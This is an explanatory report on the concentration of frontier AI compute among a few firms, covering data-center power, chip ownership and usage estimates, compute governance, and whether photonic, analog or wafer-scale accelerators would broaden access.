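# Why a Few Firms Hold Frontier AI Compute, and Whether New Kinds of Chip Would Change That

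## What a frontier cluster is and who owns them

Companies train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic these models require. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the American firm Nvidia supplies most of those used for this purpose. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. One chip is far too slow, so developers link many thousands of them to train a single model. A frontier cluster is a group of linked accelerators large enough to train the most capable models of its time. A handful of firms own most of these clusters, which sit in data centers that cost tens of billions of dollars.

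The usual explanations for why a few firms hold frontier AI compute are grid connections, capital, construction time, cooling and the fast links between chips. Engineers are also working on photonic accelerators, which do part of their arithmetic with light, and analog accelerators, which compute with continuous quantities such as current instead of digital bits. If one of these replaced the GPU, the large firms would presumably keep the advantages that come from their sites and finances, but they might lose others that depend on the GPU. Few authors have asked which advantages would last, and answering that requires first knowing what a frontier cluster contains and who owns it.

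### From the grid connection to the chip

A one-gigawatt data center site needs about as much power as Seattle uses on average. High-voltage lines bring electricity to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage before cables carry it across the campus. Many operators also generate power on site. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where the plan was to start with on-site gas turbines and add a grid connection as the site grew. Sites also have diesel generators for emergencies. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. Operators can't use these generators for much else, because emissions from a gigawatt's worth of diesel engines could reach the US threshold for major pollution permits within a few hours.

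From there the power goes to racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold the computing equipment. Nvidia's standard model fits 72 GPUs into a footprint of about half a square meter, and its processors draw over 100 kilowatts, compared with about ten for a rack in an ordinary data center. Operators pack the chips this densely because they must exchange data constantly, and the fastest links work only over short distances. The chips produce so much heat that liquid coolant has to carry it to large chillers outside the building. Switches and optical fiber connect the racks into a single cluster.

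Two measures of power are in common use, and confusing them can make a comparison wrong by a third. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), so a site with a PUE of 1.3 draws 1.3 watts for each watt that reaches its computers. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, for an overall PUE of 1.3. Where it has no better evidence about a site, it assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet firms) and 1.4 for everyone else.

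Accelerators use only part of the IT power, since the same racks also hold ordinary processors, memory and network gear. Epoch AI estimates that a site typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. So about 770 megawatts of the original gigawatt reaches the computers, and about 500 of that reaches the accelerators. At roughly 130 kilowatts a rack, 770 megawatts can power about 6,000 racks, which hold over 400,000 GPUs.

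All these figures are capacities, and average consumption is usually 60 to 80% of capacity. They are also outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that a single IT power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That ranking, from early November, placed Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, at 1,037 megawatts. Later that month, Epoch ranked Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, above it, at 1,246 megawatts. A large site is also not always one large cluster, since its owner can divide it among many users and jobs.

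### A common unit for different chips

Chip counts are a poor measure of computing power because one model of chip can do several times the work of another. Epoch therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia GPU released in 2022. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit figure instead.

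This unit measures only peak arithmetic. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, either of which can keep a cluster well below its peak. How much this matters depends on the work. Epoch AI built a second index for running AI agents, which includes memory and links, and found that the world's capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold (Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists both figures). The unit would fit new kinds of accelerator even less well. An analog chip has no natural 8-bit rating, and a photonic chip may be very fast at one operation but depend on ordinary electronics for the rest, so any claim that such a chip equals a certain number of H100s needs careful checking.

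Still, the unit is good enough to separate growth due to more power from growth due to better chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, which leaves about 1.4-fold a year for better chips. The comparison is crude, since the two records did not always belong to the same site. But if it is nearly right, the largest sites have grown more by adding power than by using better chips.

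### Who owns the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, though that figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. The rest belongs to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and to a large group of owners that Epoch does not break down.

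The 71% figure is a rough estimate. No registry of chips exists, so Epoch AI starts from chip makers' revenue and divides the chips among buyers using company statements and analysts' guesses. Epoch's newsletter put the same five firms' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show a modest rise. Some of the property counted as a hyperscaler's is also partly owned by outside investors or serves as security for loans.

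The five firms account for only a little over half of Nvidia's data center sales, according to Epoch AI's methodology. Their share rises to 71% mostly because of the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and, until recently, kept for themselves. Almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are TPUs. The industry has therefore already shifted partly away from the GPU once, and the gains went to firms that were already large, which shows that a move away from GPUs is not necessarily a move away from hyperscalers. This is a single case, however, and the TPU is a digital chip developed inside a hyperscaler, while a photonic chip from a start-up would be neither.

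Epoch's series of shares ends with 2025, and later evidence is mixed. Nvidia reported that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, has been planning to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. The largest single site now belongs to SpaceXAI, which isn't one of the five. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. That figure covers all cloud services, so it can't replace a count of AI chips.

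### Owners and users

Firms often train models on chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Here are the five largest sites by IT power at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI, with the users named in its record of single-site capacity.

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
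|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Only Prometheus has the same firm, and no other, in both columns. (The table also shows how much the choice of chip matters at a given site. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's Trainium chips, has more power than Abilene and a fifth less computing capacity.)

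The ranking is quite different when firms are compared by the computing power they use rather than what they own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's runs from 1 to 2.5 million because nobody outside Google knows how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Still, the median estimates put OpenAI, which owned almost no chips, slightly ahead of DeepMind, even though Google owned more than any other firm in the world.

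Together, the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that perhaps 16 million were in operation at the time, and concludes that these developers probably used less than half of the total. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, image and video models, and other uses. Use may be concentrating faster than ownership, though. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and kept outgrowing the world's stock at that rate, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration, but the scenario would not require any change in who owns the chips.

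Renting lets a developer reach the frontier without applying for a grid connection, but it is still expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The division between owners and renters is also starting to become less clear. SpaceXAI, until recently a developer that used its own chips, has rented out all of its older Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Meta rents from Google. In November 2026 the economics writer Matthew Klein described one change in American investment as the labs becoming hyperscalers (Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*). If that continues, two or three more very large firms will become owners, but there will still be only a few.

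### Why ownership matters for governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing hardware is the best target for governments that want to oversee advanced AI, because they can find and count it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but a frontier cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialized chips, a great deal of electricity, large cooling equipment and a long round of permits. Sastry and colleagues call this detectability. Whoever holds the chips can also deny others access to them, and the quantity of computing is easy to measure. Governments would also have few actors to deal with, since a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips and a relatively small number of data centers house much of the compute behind frontier models. The paper cites an estimate that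 only about 140 data centers above 100 megawatts existed worldwide in 2023.

A regulator could ask cloud companies to report very large training runs, or require them to refuse service to a developer that breaks the rules. Because five firms hold most of the compute, such a rule would need to cover only a few companies. Renting also makes oversight easier, because the cluster's owner can see some of what the developer is doing and can cut it off.

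The case that large AI sites can be detected has become stronger since 2024. Sastry and colleagues considered machines that drew up to dozens of megawatts, and the largest sites now draw at least twenty times as much. Epoch has no legal powers and works largely from satellite images and permits, yet by September 2026 it had located sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. It has even estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. A site can usually be recognized by the row of chillers beside it.

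Finding a data center is easier, however, than knowing what happens inside it. Epoch often cannot tell who is using a site it has mapped, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a regulator would depend on owners to report what their machines are doing, which raises privacy problems. They also mention that someone might put a data center underground, and that training spread over many smaller sites would undermine the whole approach. They count the concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute. Having few owners makes oversight practicable, but their power is also a reason to oversee them. If a new accelerator let small firms train frontier models in ordinary buildings, that concentration would be less of a worry, but the regulator's job would become much harder.

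### Three kinds of advantage

The word "scale" covers at least three different advantages that the large owners have, and a new chip would not affect all of them in the same way.

An economy of scale is a fall in the cost per unit of computing as a site or firm grows. Epoch's guide points out that a company building one five-gigawatt data center needs regulatory approval for one site, while a company building five one-gigawatt data centers needs it for five. Larger firms can also get lower prices. Epoch's ownership estimates assume that hyperscalers pay Nvidia a little less per chip than the average customer does. A smaller rival pays more for each unit of computing and earns less, but it can still train the model.

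A harsher barrier is minimum size, the smallest cluster or budget with which a frontier training run is possible at all. The computing that goes into a run is the number of chips multiplied by their useful speed and by the time they run, so a smaller cluster can make up for its size by running longer, but only within narrow limits. SpaceXAI trained its Grok 4 model, released in 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a run of that kind takes three months, a developer with a tenth of the chips would need two and a half years. The compute in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate the frontier would by then have moved on by a factor of more than fifty. Paying the same price per chip as everybody else would not help this developer. The minimum is also rising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest run could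 use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, more than any single site held in late 2026.

A firm can also have a head start, an advantage that comes from already holding something scarce, whatever the cost per unit. Suppose two firms each want a gigawatt of power in the same county, and one signed for its grid connection three years ago while the other applied last month. They may pay the same price for power, plan identical buildings and be able to afford any minimum investment, but the second firm still has to wait for its connection. A head start wears off once the scarce thing becomes plentiful, while an economy of scale can persist.

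We can tell these advantages apart by asking what would hold back a newcomer with a good design today. If it would pay more per unit, the obstacle is economy of scale. If it is too small to begin, the obstacle is minimum size. If it has the money and the plans but still can't start before 2030, the obstacle is another firm's head start. Some advantages are of more than one kind. A firm that borrows cheaply pays less for each unit of computing, and it can also raise a sum that others can't raise at any interest rate.

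Each of the advantages discussed below, from the grid connection to the links between chips, can be sorted in this way. The sorting does not settle whether an advantage would carry over, meaning remain after some other accelerator had replaced today's chips. A grid connection is useful whichever chips it powers, so that head start would probably carry over. Whether minimum size would remain an advantage is harder to predict. A chip that did ten times the work per watt would let a developer match today's frontier cluster with a tenth of the power, but the owners of the largest sites could buy the same chip, and the frontier would advance.

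## The case that concentration would outlast GPUs

Concentration could outlast the GPU even if new chips work as well as hoped. If anyone can buy a better accelerator, the firms with the most money and electric power can buy the most of them. If everyone's computing capacity rose tenfold, a firm with twenty times its rival's capacity would still have twenty times as much.

### Access and performance

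Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, turned this reasoning into a small model. A developer spends some amount of money, i, on the computing for a training run. Hardware converts the money into operations, and algorithms convert the operations into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h(i) is the number of operations that i dollars buy, f_a gives the performance that a number of operations yields, and p is the performance of the finished model. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word, and "capability" to mean what the model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems. A capability may appear abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

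Both functions improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A new accelerator would improve f_h but not f_a. Pilz and colleagues were considering gradual progress in ordinary hardware, so applying their model to a photonic or analog chip is an inference. It seems safe because the formula depends on operations per dollar, not on how a chip performs them.

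Any improvement in f_h has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that any given budget, large or small, buys more performance. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a leading developer, a company of moderate means and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". As computing gets cheaper, the leading developer can train such a model first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By that time the leading developer can do new things that the other two can't.

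The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the improvements at the same time, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. The first assumption makes small firms look more competitive than they are. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Few others could raise their spending nearly that fast, so the lead grew for reasons unrelated to the chip.

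### One gigawatt against 50 megawatts

The table compares two hypothetical firms, one with 1,000 megawatts of IT power and one with 50 megawatts. Both replace their equipment with a system that is ten times as efficient. The gain has to apply to the whole system because the accelerators draw only part of a site's power. The table gives each firm's computing capacity as the number of megawatts of today's equipment that would match it. It also includes some cases in which the two firms are not treated alike.

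| Case | Larger firm | Smaller firm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's equipment | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 |
| Both get the new system | 10,000 | 500 | 20 to 1 |
| Both get it, and the larger firm also adds power for a year at the pace of the record site | 23,000 | 500 | 46 to 1 |
| Only the larger firm gets it | 10,000 | 50 | 200 to 1 |
| Only the smaller firm gets it | 1,000 | 500 | 2 to 1 |

When both firms get the new system, the smaller one has as much compute as 500 megawatts provides today. The fifth-largest site in the world had about 636 megawatts in November 2026, so a firm whose site was nowhere near the top would come close to today's top five. This is the access effect. But the larger firm would have the equivalent of ten gigawatts, and a training run that takes it three months would still take the smaller firm five years.

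Part of this result is true by definition. The minimum size for a frontier run rises with the largest cluster, so a gain that everyone shares can't bring anyone new to the frontier.

How much worse the smaller firm's model would be depends on f_a, which flattens out as computing increases. Suppose, for illustration, that a language model's prediction error falls by 11% with each tenfold increase in computing, roughly the rate that early studies of scaling reported. A developer with a twentieth of the leader's computing would then have an error about 16% higher than the leader's. If the new system gave both firms ten times as much computing, both errors would fall by 11%, and the smaller firm's would still be about 16% higher. The absolute gap between them would shrink by 11%, which would help the smaller firm a little.

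The example measures a firm's budget in power, while Pilz and colleagues measure it in dollars. Power is probably the better measure for a firm that can't get more electricity. But a chip that did ten times the work per watt and cost ten times as much would change very little for a firm short of money.

### Why cheaper computing has not meant smaller budgets

The larger firm could respond to a better chip by keeping its computing capacity the same and saving nine-tenths of the electricity. The case for lasting concentration therefore requires some reason to think that leaders would instead use the gain to build bigger models.

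Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe an economy of scale that favors developers with many users. Training a large model is expensive, but a developer pays for it once. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Answering each additional question then costs very little, so the developer with the most users can spread the cost of training most thinly. This advantage would exist even if large and small developers paid the same for each unit of computing, so it would carry over to any new chip.

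Developers have responded to cheaper computing by spending more on it. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the computing behind frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year over about 15 years while spending on it grew 3.1-fold a year, so the cost of an operation fell by about a quarter each year. A cheaper chip would reduce the fixed cost and leave room for more developers only if everyone kept training the same model. As the cost of a frontier model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which Korinek and Vipra describe as a growing push toward natural monopoly. They add that the market for AI is growing too, and that it is unclear whether the market or the cost will grow faster.

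They also suggest that breakthroughs such as quantum computing or neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, might ease concentration. They mean concentration in the chip market, where, by one estimate from early 2024, Nvidia had 98% of data center GPU sales. A rival could take much of that business from Nvidia without increasing the number of firms that can fill a gigawatt site.

Marty and Warin (2025), in *Territorial Control of Data and Compute in Generative AI*, examine a sudden efficiency gain. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trained a strong model for about $6 million on 2,000 Nvidia GPUs, when comparable models were thought to need 16,000 GPUs and $80 million or more. (Marty and Warin mistakenly call DeepSeek "fictitious but plausible"; it is a real company.) DeepSeek published its model, and the large firms could study and copy its methods. According to Marty and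 Warin, the gain advanced the frontier for the whole industry without changing who controlled it. OpenAI and Google then planned even larger systems.

DeepSeek's gains came from training methods, however, and a new chip would spread differently. Anyone can copy a published method immediately and almost for free, but manufacturers have to make chips, and there may not be enough for everyone. The assumption of equal access is therefore roughly right in f_a for methods that developers publish, but more doubtful in f_h.

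The case predicts that only a few firms will lead, but which firms those are could change a good deal. SpaceXAI, which dates only from March 2023, entered the market with ordinary GPUs and a great deal of money. Within 17 months it had a model that ranked third in the world on a popular leaderboard, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. According to Epoch AI, its Colossus 1 site held the record for computing capacity by September 2024, and sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have since held it.

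### Efficiency and site power

Chips have been improving for years, and the leading firms' largest sites have still drawn more and more power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that the efficiency of the best GPUs and TPUs has doubled about every two years. At that rate, the owner of a site could do the same work with 29% less power every year. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power of the largest site doubles every ten months, so it rises more than fivefold in the time that efficiency doubles. The efficiency estimate dates from 2024 and covers chips rather than whole sites, but it agrees with the roughly 1.4-fold a year that better chips have contributed to the growth of the record sites.

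The hyperscalers, the largest owners, also increased their share of AI compute in 2024 and 2025, two years in which chips would have become about twice as efficient. Between 2019 and 2025, the performance of each chip in leading AI supercomputers improved about 1.6-fold a year, while companies' share of the computing power in an older Epoch AI dataset doubled from 40% to 80%. That dataset compares companies with public and academic owners, so it can't show whether small companies lost share to large ones.

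This is decent evidence that the leaders keep growing as chips improve. It is weaker evidence that better chips caused the growth, since demand for AI would have made sites larger anyway. At 40% a year, a tenfold gain takes nearly seven years, and nobody has seen how the leaders would respond to getting it all at once. They might not have enough customers to keep ten times the computing busy, and so might build less for a while. A smaller firm that kept building would then narrow the ratio between them.

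### Accelerators other than GPUs

The industry has also tried replacing the GPU. Google, the largest owner of AI compute, relies mostly on its TPUs. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. They provide as much computing power as 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. Those shipments equaled about half of Google's entire stock of TPUs at the end of 2025.

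Amazon also built a cluster for Anthropic, Project Rainier, with nearly half a million of its own Trainium2 chips, and had it running less than a year after announcing it. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana is part of the project, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus had cost $39.3 billion by October 2026. In China, Huawei fills its Inner Mongolia site with Ascend chips it designed.

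Amazon's New Carlisle site was the largest in the world by IT power in early November, even though its chips don't seem to be better than GPUs. The site gets about 790 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, while Stargate Abilene gets about 1,240. The power figures are rough, so the true difference could be much smaller. Amazon could build the site because it had the power and the money, and it would still have both if it changed chips again.

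But all of these accelerators came from very large firms that meant to use them, so unsurprisingly they didn't spread compute across more firms. Designing chips at this scale is unusual even among hyperscalers. Epoch AI finds that Meta and Microsoft, which also have chip programs, produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon. GPUs are more widely spread because Nvidia sells them to anyone who can pay. We can't tell from these cases what would happen if an independent company sold a better chip on the open market.

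### If some firms get the chip first

The basic example assumes that both firms install the new system on the same day, which is unlikely. If only the larger firm had it, its lead would grow from 20-to-1 to 200-to-1. Pilz and colleagues think unequal access would usually favor large firms. Firms that design their own hardware get it early and probably pay less for it than outside customers do. A developer with a close partner can also influence the design of the next chip, which a small firm renting the same chips cannot. According to Amazon, engineers at Anthropic talk almost daily with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designers, about how future Trainium chips should work.

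The leaders would be hurt in the opposite case, where a smaller firm had the system to itself, because that firm would then trail by only 2 to 1. This is plausible, since a firm that has just spent tens of billions of dollars on a site full of working chips has a reason to wait before replacing them that a newcomer with an empty building doesn't have. But the newcomer's advantage would last only until the larger firm placed its order, unless the chip's maker turned away the richest customers in the market or couldn't supply them.

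### Performance ceilings

Pilz and colleagues grant that the larger firm's lead can disappear if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room for improvement. In other cases performance can keep improving, but nobody benefits. For example, recognizing rare words better doesn't improve a voice-controlled device that only has to recognize a fixed set of commands. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the performance effect stops because better chips do little for it, but the access effect continues because every improvement in f_h still brings the smaller firms closer.

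Rapidly diminishing returns would have much the same effect. In the illustration above, both firms' errors fall toward zero, but the smaller firm's is always 16% higher. If computing can't reduce the error below some minimum, both firms approach that minimum and the percentage gap between them shrinks toward zero.

Whether frontier models are near a ceiling depends on the task. A filter for harmful messages may be near one already. The leaders seem to expect general-purpose models to keep becoming more useful, since otherwise they would have little reason to double the power of the largest site every ten months, though they could be wrong. In trading or litigation, where the goal is to beat an opponent, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such fields.

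Demand for computing could keep growing even if models stopped getting better. A firm with twenty times the capacity of a rival can run twenty times as many copies of an equally good model, or run them faster. It may also have used its early lead to build the model into products that people find hard to leave, as Google did when it put its chatbot into its search engine and office software. The larger firm could therefore lose its technical advantage and still own most of the compute.

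### Whether rank is what matters

The strongest objection is that even if the whole model is right, the ratio may not matter. A firm that goes from 50 megawatts to the equivalent of 500 can do things it couldn't do before, and it makes no difference to a hospital or bank using its models that another firm has ten gigawatts. Smaller developers can also specialize. Pilz and colleagues mention models for finance and coding assistance that beat GPT-4 in their niches but fall well short of it in general. And many people don't need a cluster, because they can pay to use a leading model or download one that its developer has released.

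This is right for some purposes, and the case for lasting concentration does not refute it. The number of organizations that can build a good medical assistant depends on the access effect, and a better chip would raise that number. The ratio matters when we ask who finds new capabilities first, who can outbid or outperform everyone else, or whose training runs a government should watch most closely. On those questions, the performance effect keeps the largest owners ahead.

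Both effects matter for dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to encounter most of these capabilities first, which is a reason to oversee those developers closely. But a model that helps somebody carry out a cyberattack or design a weapon remains dangerous even when a better model exists. The leaders may be able to use their stronger models for defense, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even a very capable model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

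Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments and large developers to use the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to prepare defenses. A sudden improvement in hardware would shorten that time. If the energy efficiency of chips kept improving by 40% a year and nothing else changed, it would take nearly seven years before a smaller firm with a 50-megawatt site could do a training run that needs 500 megawatts today. With a system ten times as efficient as today's, the firm could do that run as soon as it could buy and install the hardware.

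## The case that a better chip would open the field

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, like the one that trained Grok 4, would draw about 84 megawatts of IT power if it used as much power per H100-equivalent as SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 site. Very few buildings can get that much power. If a new accelerator did the same work with a hundredth of the power, and the equipment around it needed proportionately less, the cluster would draw less than one megawatt. Large office buildings and small factories already have connections of that size, and a university could put such a cluster in a basement.

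The largest owners could buy the same accelerator, but the 1,000-megawatt firm in the earlier example would keep its 20-to-1 lead over the 50-megawatt firm only if it could fill its site with the new chips. If a chip draws a hundredth of the power but costs as much per operation as a GPU, filling the site would cost about a hundred times as much as filling it with GPUs. Neither firm would then be short of power, so the lead would shrink to the ratio of their budgets. If the smaller firm had a third of the leader's money, it would trail by 3 to 1 instead of 20 to 1.

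An efficient chip would therefore most help firms that have money but can't get a grid connection, and would help the university less. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so 100,000 of them would cost at least $2.5 billion. To reach small owners, the new chips would have to be cheap as well as efficient. The companies building them claim gains in speed and efficiency. Wider ownership is only an inference from those claims, so the case depends on how the chips work and what they have done so far.

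### Multiplying with currents

Running or training a model is mostly multiplying matrices by vectors. The matrix holds the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and the vector holds the data passing through the model. A GPU keeps most of the weights in separate memory chips and has to fetch them. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes only a few.

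The most studied kind of analog accelerator avoids fetching weights by multiplying inside the memory that stores them. It has a grid of wires, with a small device connecting the horizontal and vertical wires at each crossing. The device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a weight. The chip applies the inputs as voltages on the horizontal wires. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a vertical wire add up, so the total current in each vertical wire is a sum of products, which is one entry of the answer.

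Take a matrix with rows (2, 3) and (4, 1) and the vector (1, 2). The chip sets conductances of 2, 3, 4 and 1 microsiemens and applies 0.1 and 0.2 volts. The two output currents, in microamperes, are:

I₁ = 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8

I₂ = 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.6

Multiplying by ten gives the right answer, (8, 6). All four multiplications happen at once, and an array with 256 rows and columns does 65,536 of them in a single step. Conductances can't be negative, so *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) represents negative weights by subtracting the output of a reference array. The chip also uses power to convert digital inputs into voltages and to convert the resulting currents back into digital values.

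### Multiplying with light

A photonic accelerator can do the same sum using the brightness of light. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine built at Microsoft in which 16 tiny LEDs encode the inputs. Lenses spread the light of each LED along one row of a modulator, a device like a small display whose pixels each reflect a set fraction of the light. A photodetector under each column adds up the light that reaches it. For the matrix above, the LEDs would shine at brightness 1 and 2. The pixels in the first column would reflect 20% and 30% of the light, and those in the second 40% and 10%, so the detectors would read 0.8 and 0.6. A second modulator handles negative weights. Analog circuits do the remaining operations and send the result back to the LEDs about every 20 nanoseconds until the values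 settle.

Most photonic chips instead guide light through channels in silicon. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) compares three such designs, including meshes of Mach-Zehnder interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. They interfere with each other, and the delay determines what fraction of the light leaves through each of two exits. That fraction acts as a weight. Another design uses microscopic rings, each tuned to one color of light, which it divides between a positive and a negative output.

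One advantage of photonic chips is that delay hardly grows with the number of connections, although a signal in a silicon light channel travels no faster than one in a good electrical line, as Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*. Many colors of light can also share one channel, and the multiplication itself needs very little energy. Most of the energy goes into creating and reading signals at the edges of the array. In the ideal case, this energy grows with the number of rows, while the work done grows with the square of that number, so a large array would be much more efficient than a small one.

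Large arrays are hard to build, however. In an interferometer mesh with 100 inputs, a beam may pass through 101 splitters. If each loses 5% of the light, as in one of the components that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider, about 0.5% remains. But they think meshes larger than 100 by 100 are feasible if manufacturers can reduce the losses. Arrays of rings are limited instead by the number of colors available. By their rule, 100 inputs sampled ten billion times a second need ten terahertz of optical bandwidth, but the usual telecommunications band is four terahertz wide. Language models use much larger matrices, so a chip with 128-by-128 cores would have to cut a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix into 1,024 tiles.

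### Wafer-scale chips and more distant designs

A wafer-scale chip also reduces the need to fetch weights, but it uses ordinary digital arithmetic. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but the American company Cerebras leaves it whole. According to Patel and Singh, its WSE-3 covers 46,225 square millimeters, about 57 times the area of an H100, and has 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on the same silicon. That memory can hold about 22 billion weights at 16 bits each, and larger models are stored in external memory. The chip can train models as well as run them.

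Cerebras's design is also the only one in this group with very large orders. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, for more than $10 billion, to run its models. Those 750 megawatts exceed the IT power of Meta's Prometheus site. The order shows that an alternative to the GPU can succeed commercially, but the capacity will go to a company that is already a leading developer.

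Neuromorphic and superconducting chips are further off. Many neuromorphic designs save power by sending brief pulses only when there is information to transmit. Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance but work only at extremely low temperatures, which would make an ordinary building less suitable. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) covers dozens of approaches, including one that combines light with superconducting circuits, and describes neuromorphic photonics as still primarily an academic pursuit.

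### What photonic machines have run

The table covers the main photonic and analog results. The last column matters most for frontier training.

| System | Date | What it did | Trains or only runs models |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 64-core memory chip | 2023 | Classified small images, with room for about 4 million weights | Only runs |
| Lightmatter's Envise | April 2025 | Ran image, text and game-playing models, including ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) | Only runs |
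| Lightelligence's PACE | April 2025 | Solved optimization puzzles with a 64-by-64 matrix | Neither |
| Microsoft's optical computer | September 2025 | Classified small images with up to 4,096 weights | Only runs |
| Analog design of Wu and colleagues | September 2026 | Trained language models of up to 123.6 million weights | Trains, in simulation |
| Sixteen-chip flash memory cluster | November 2026 | Did the main multiplications of 8-billion-weight language models | Only runs |

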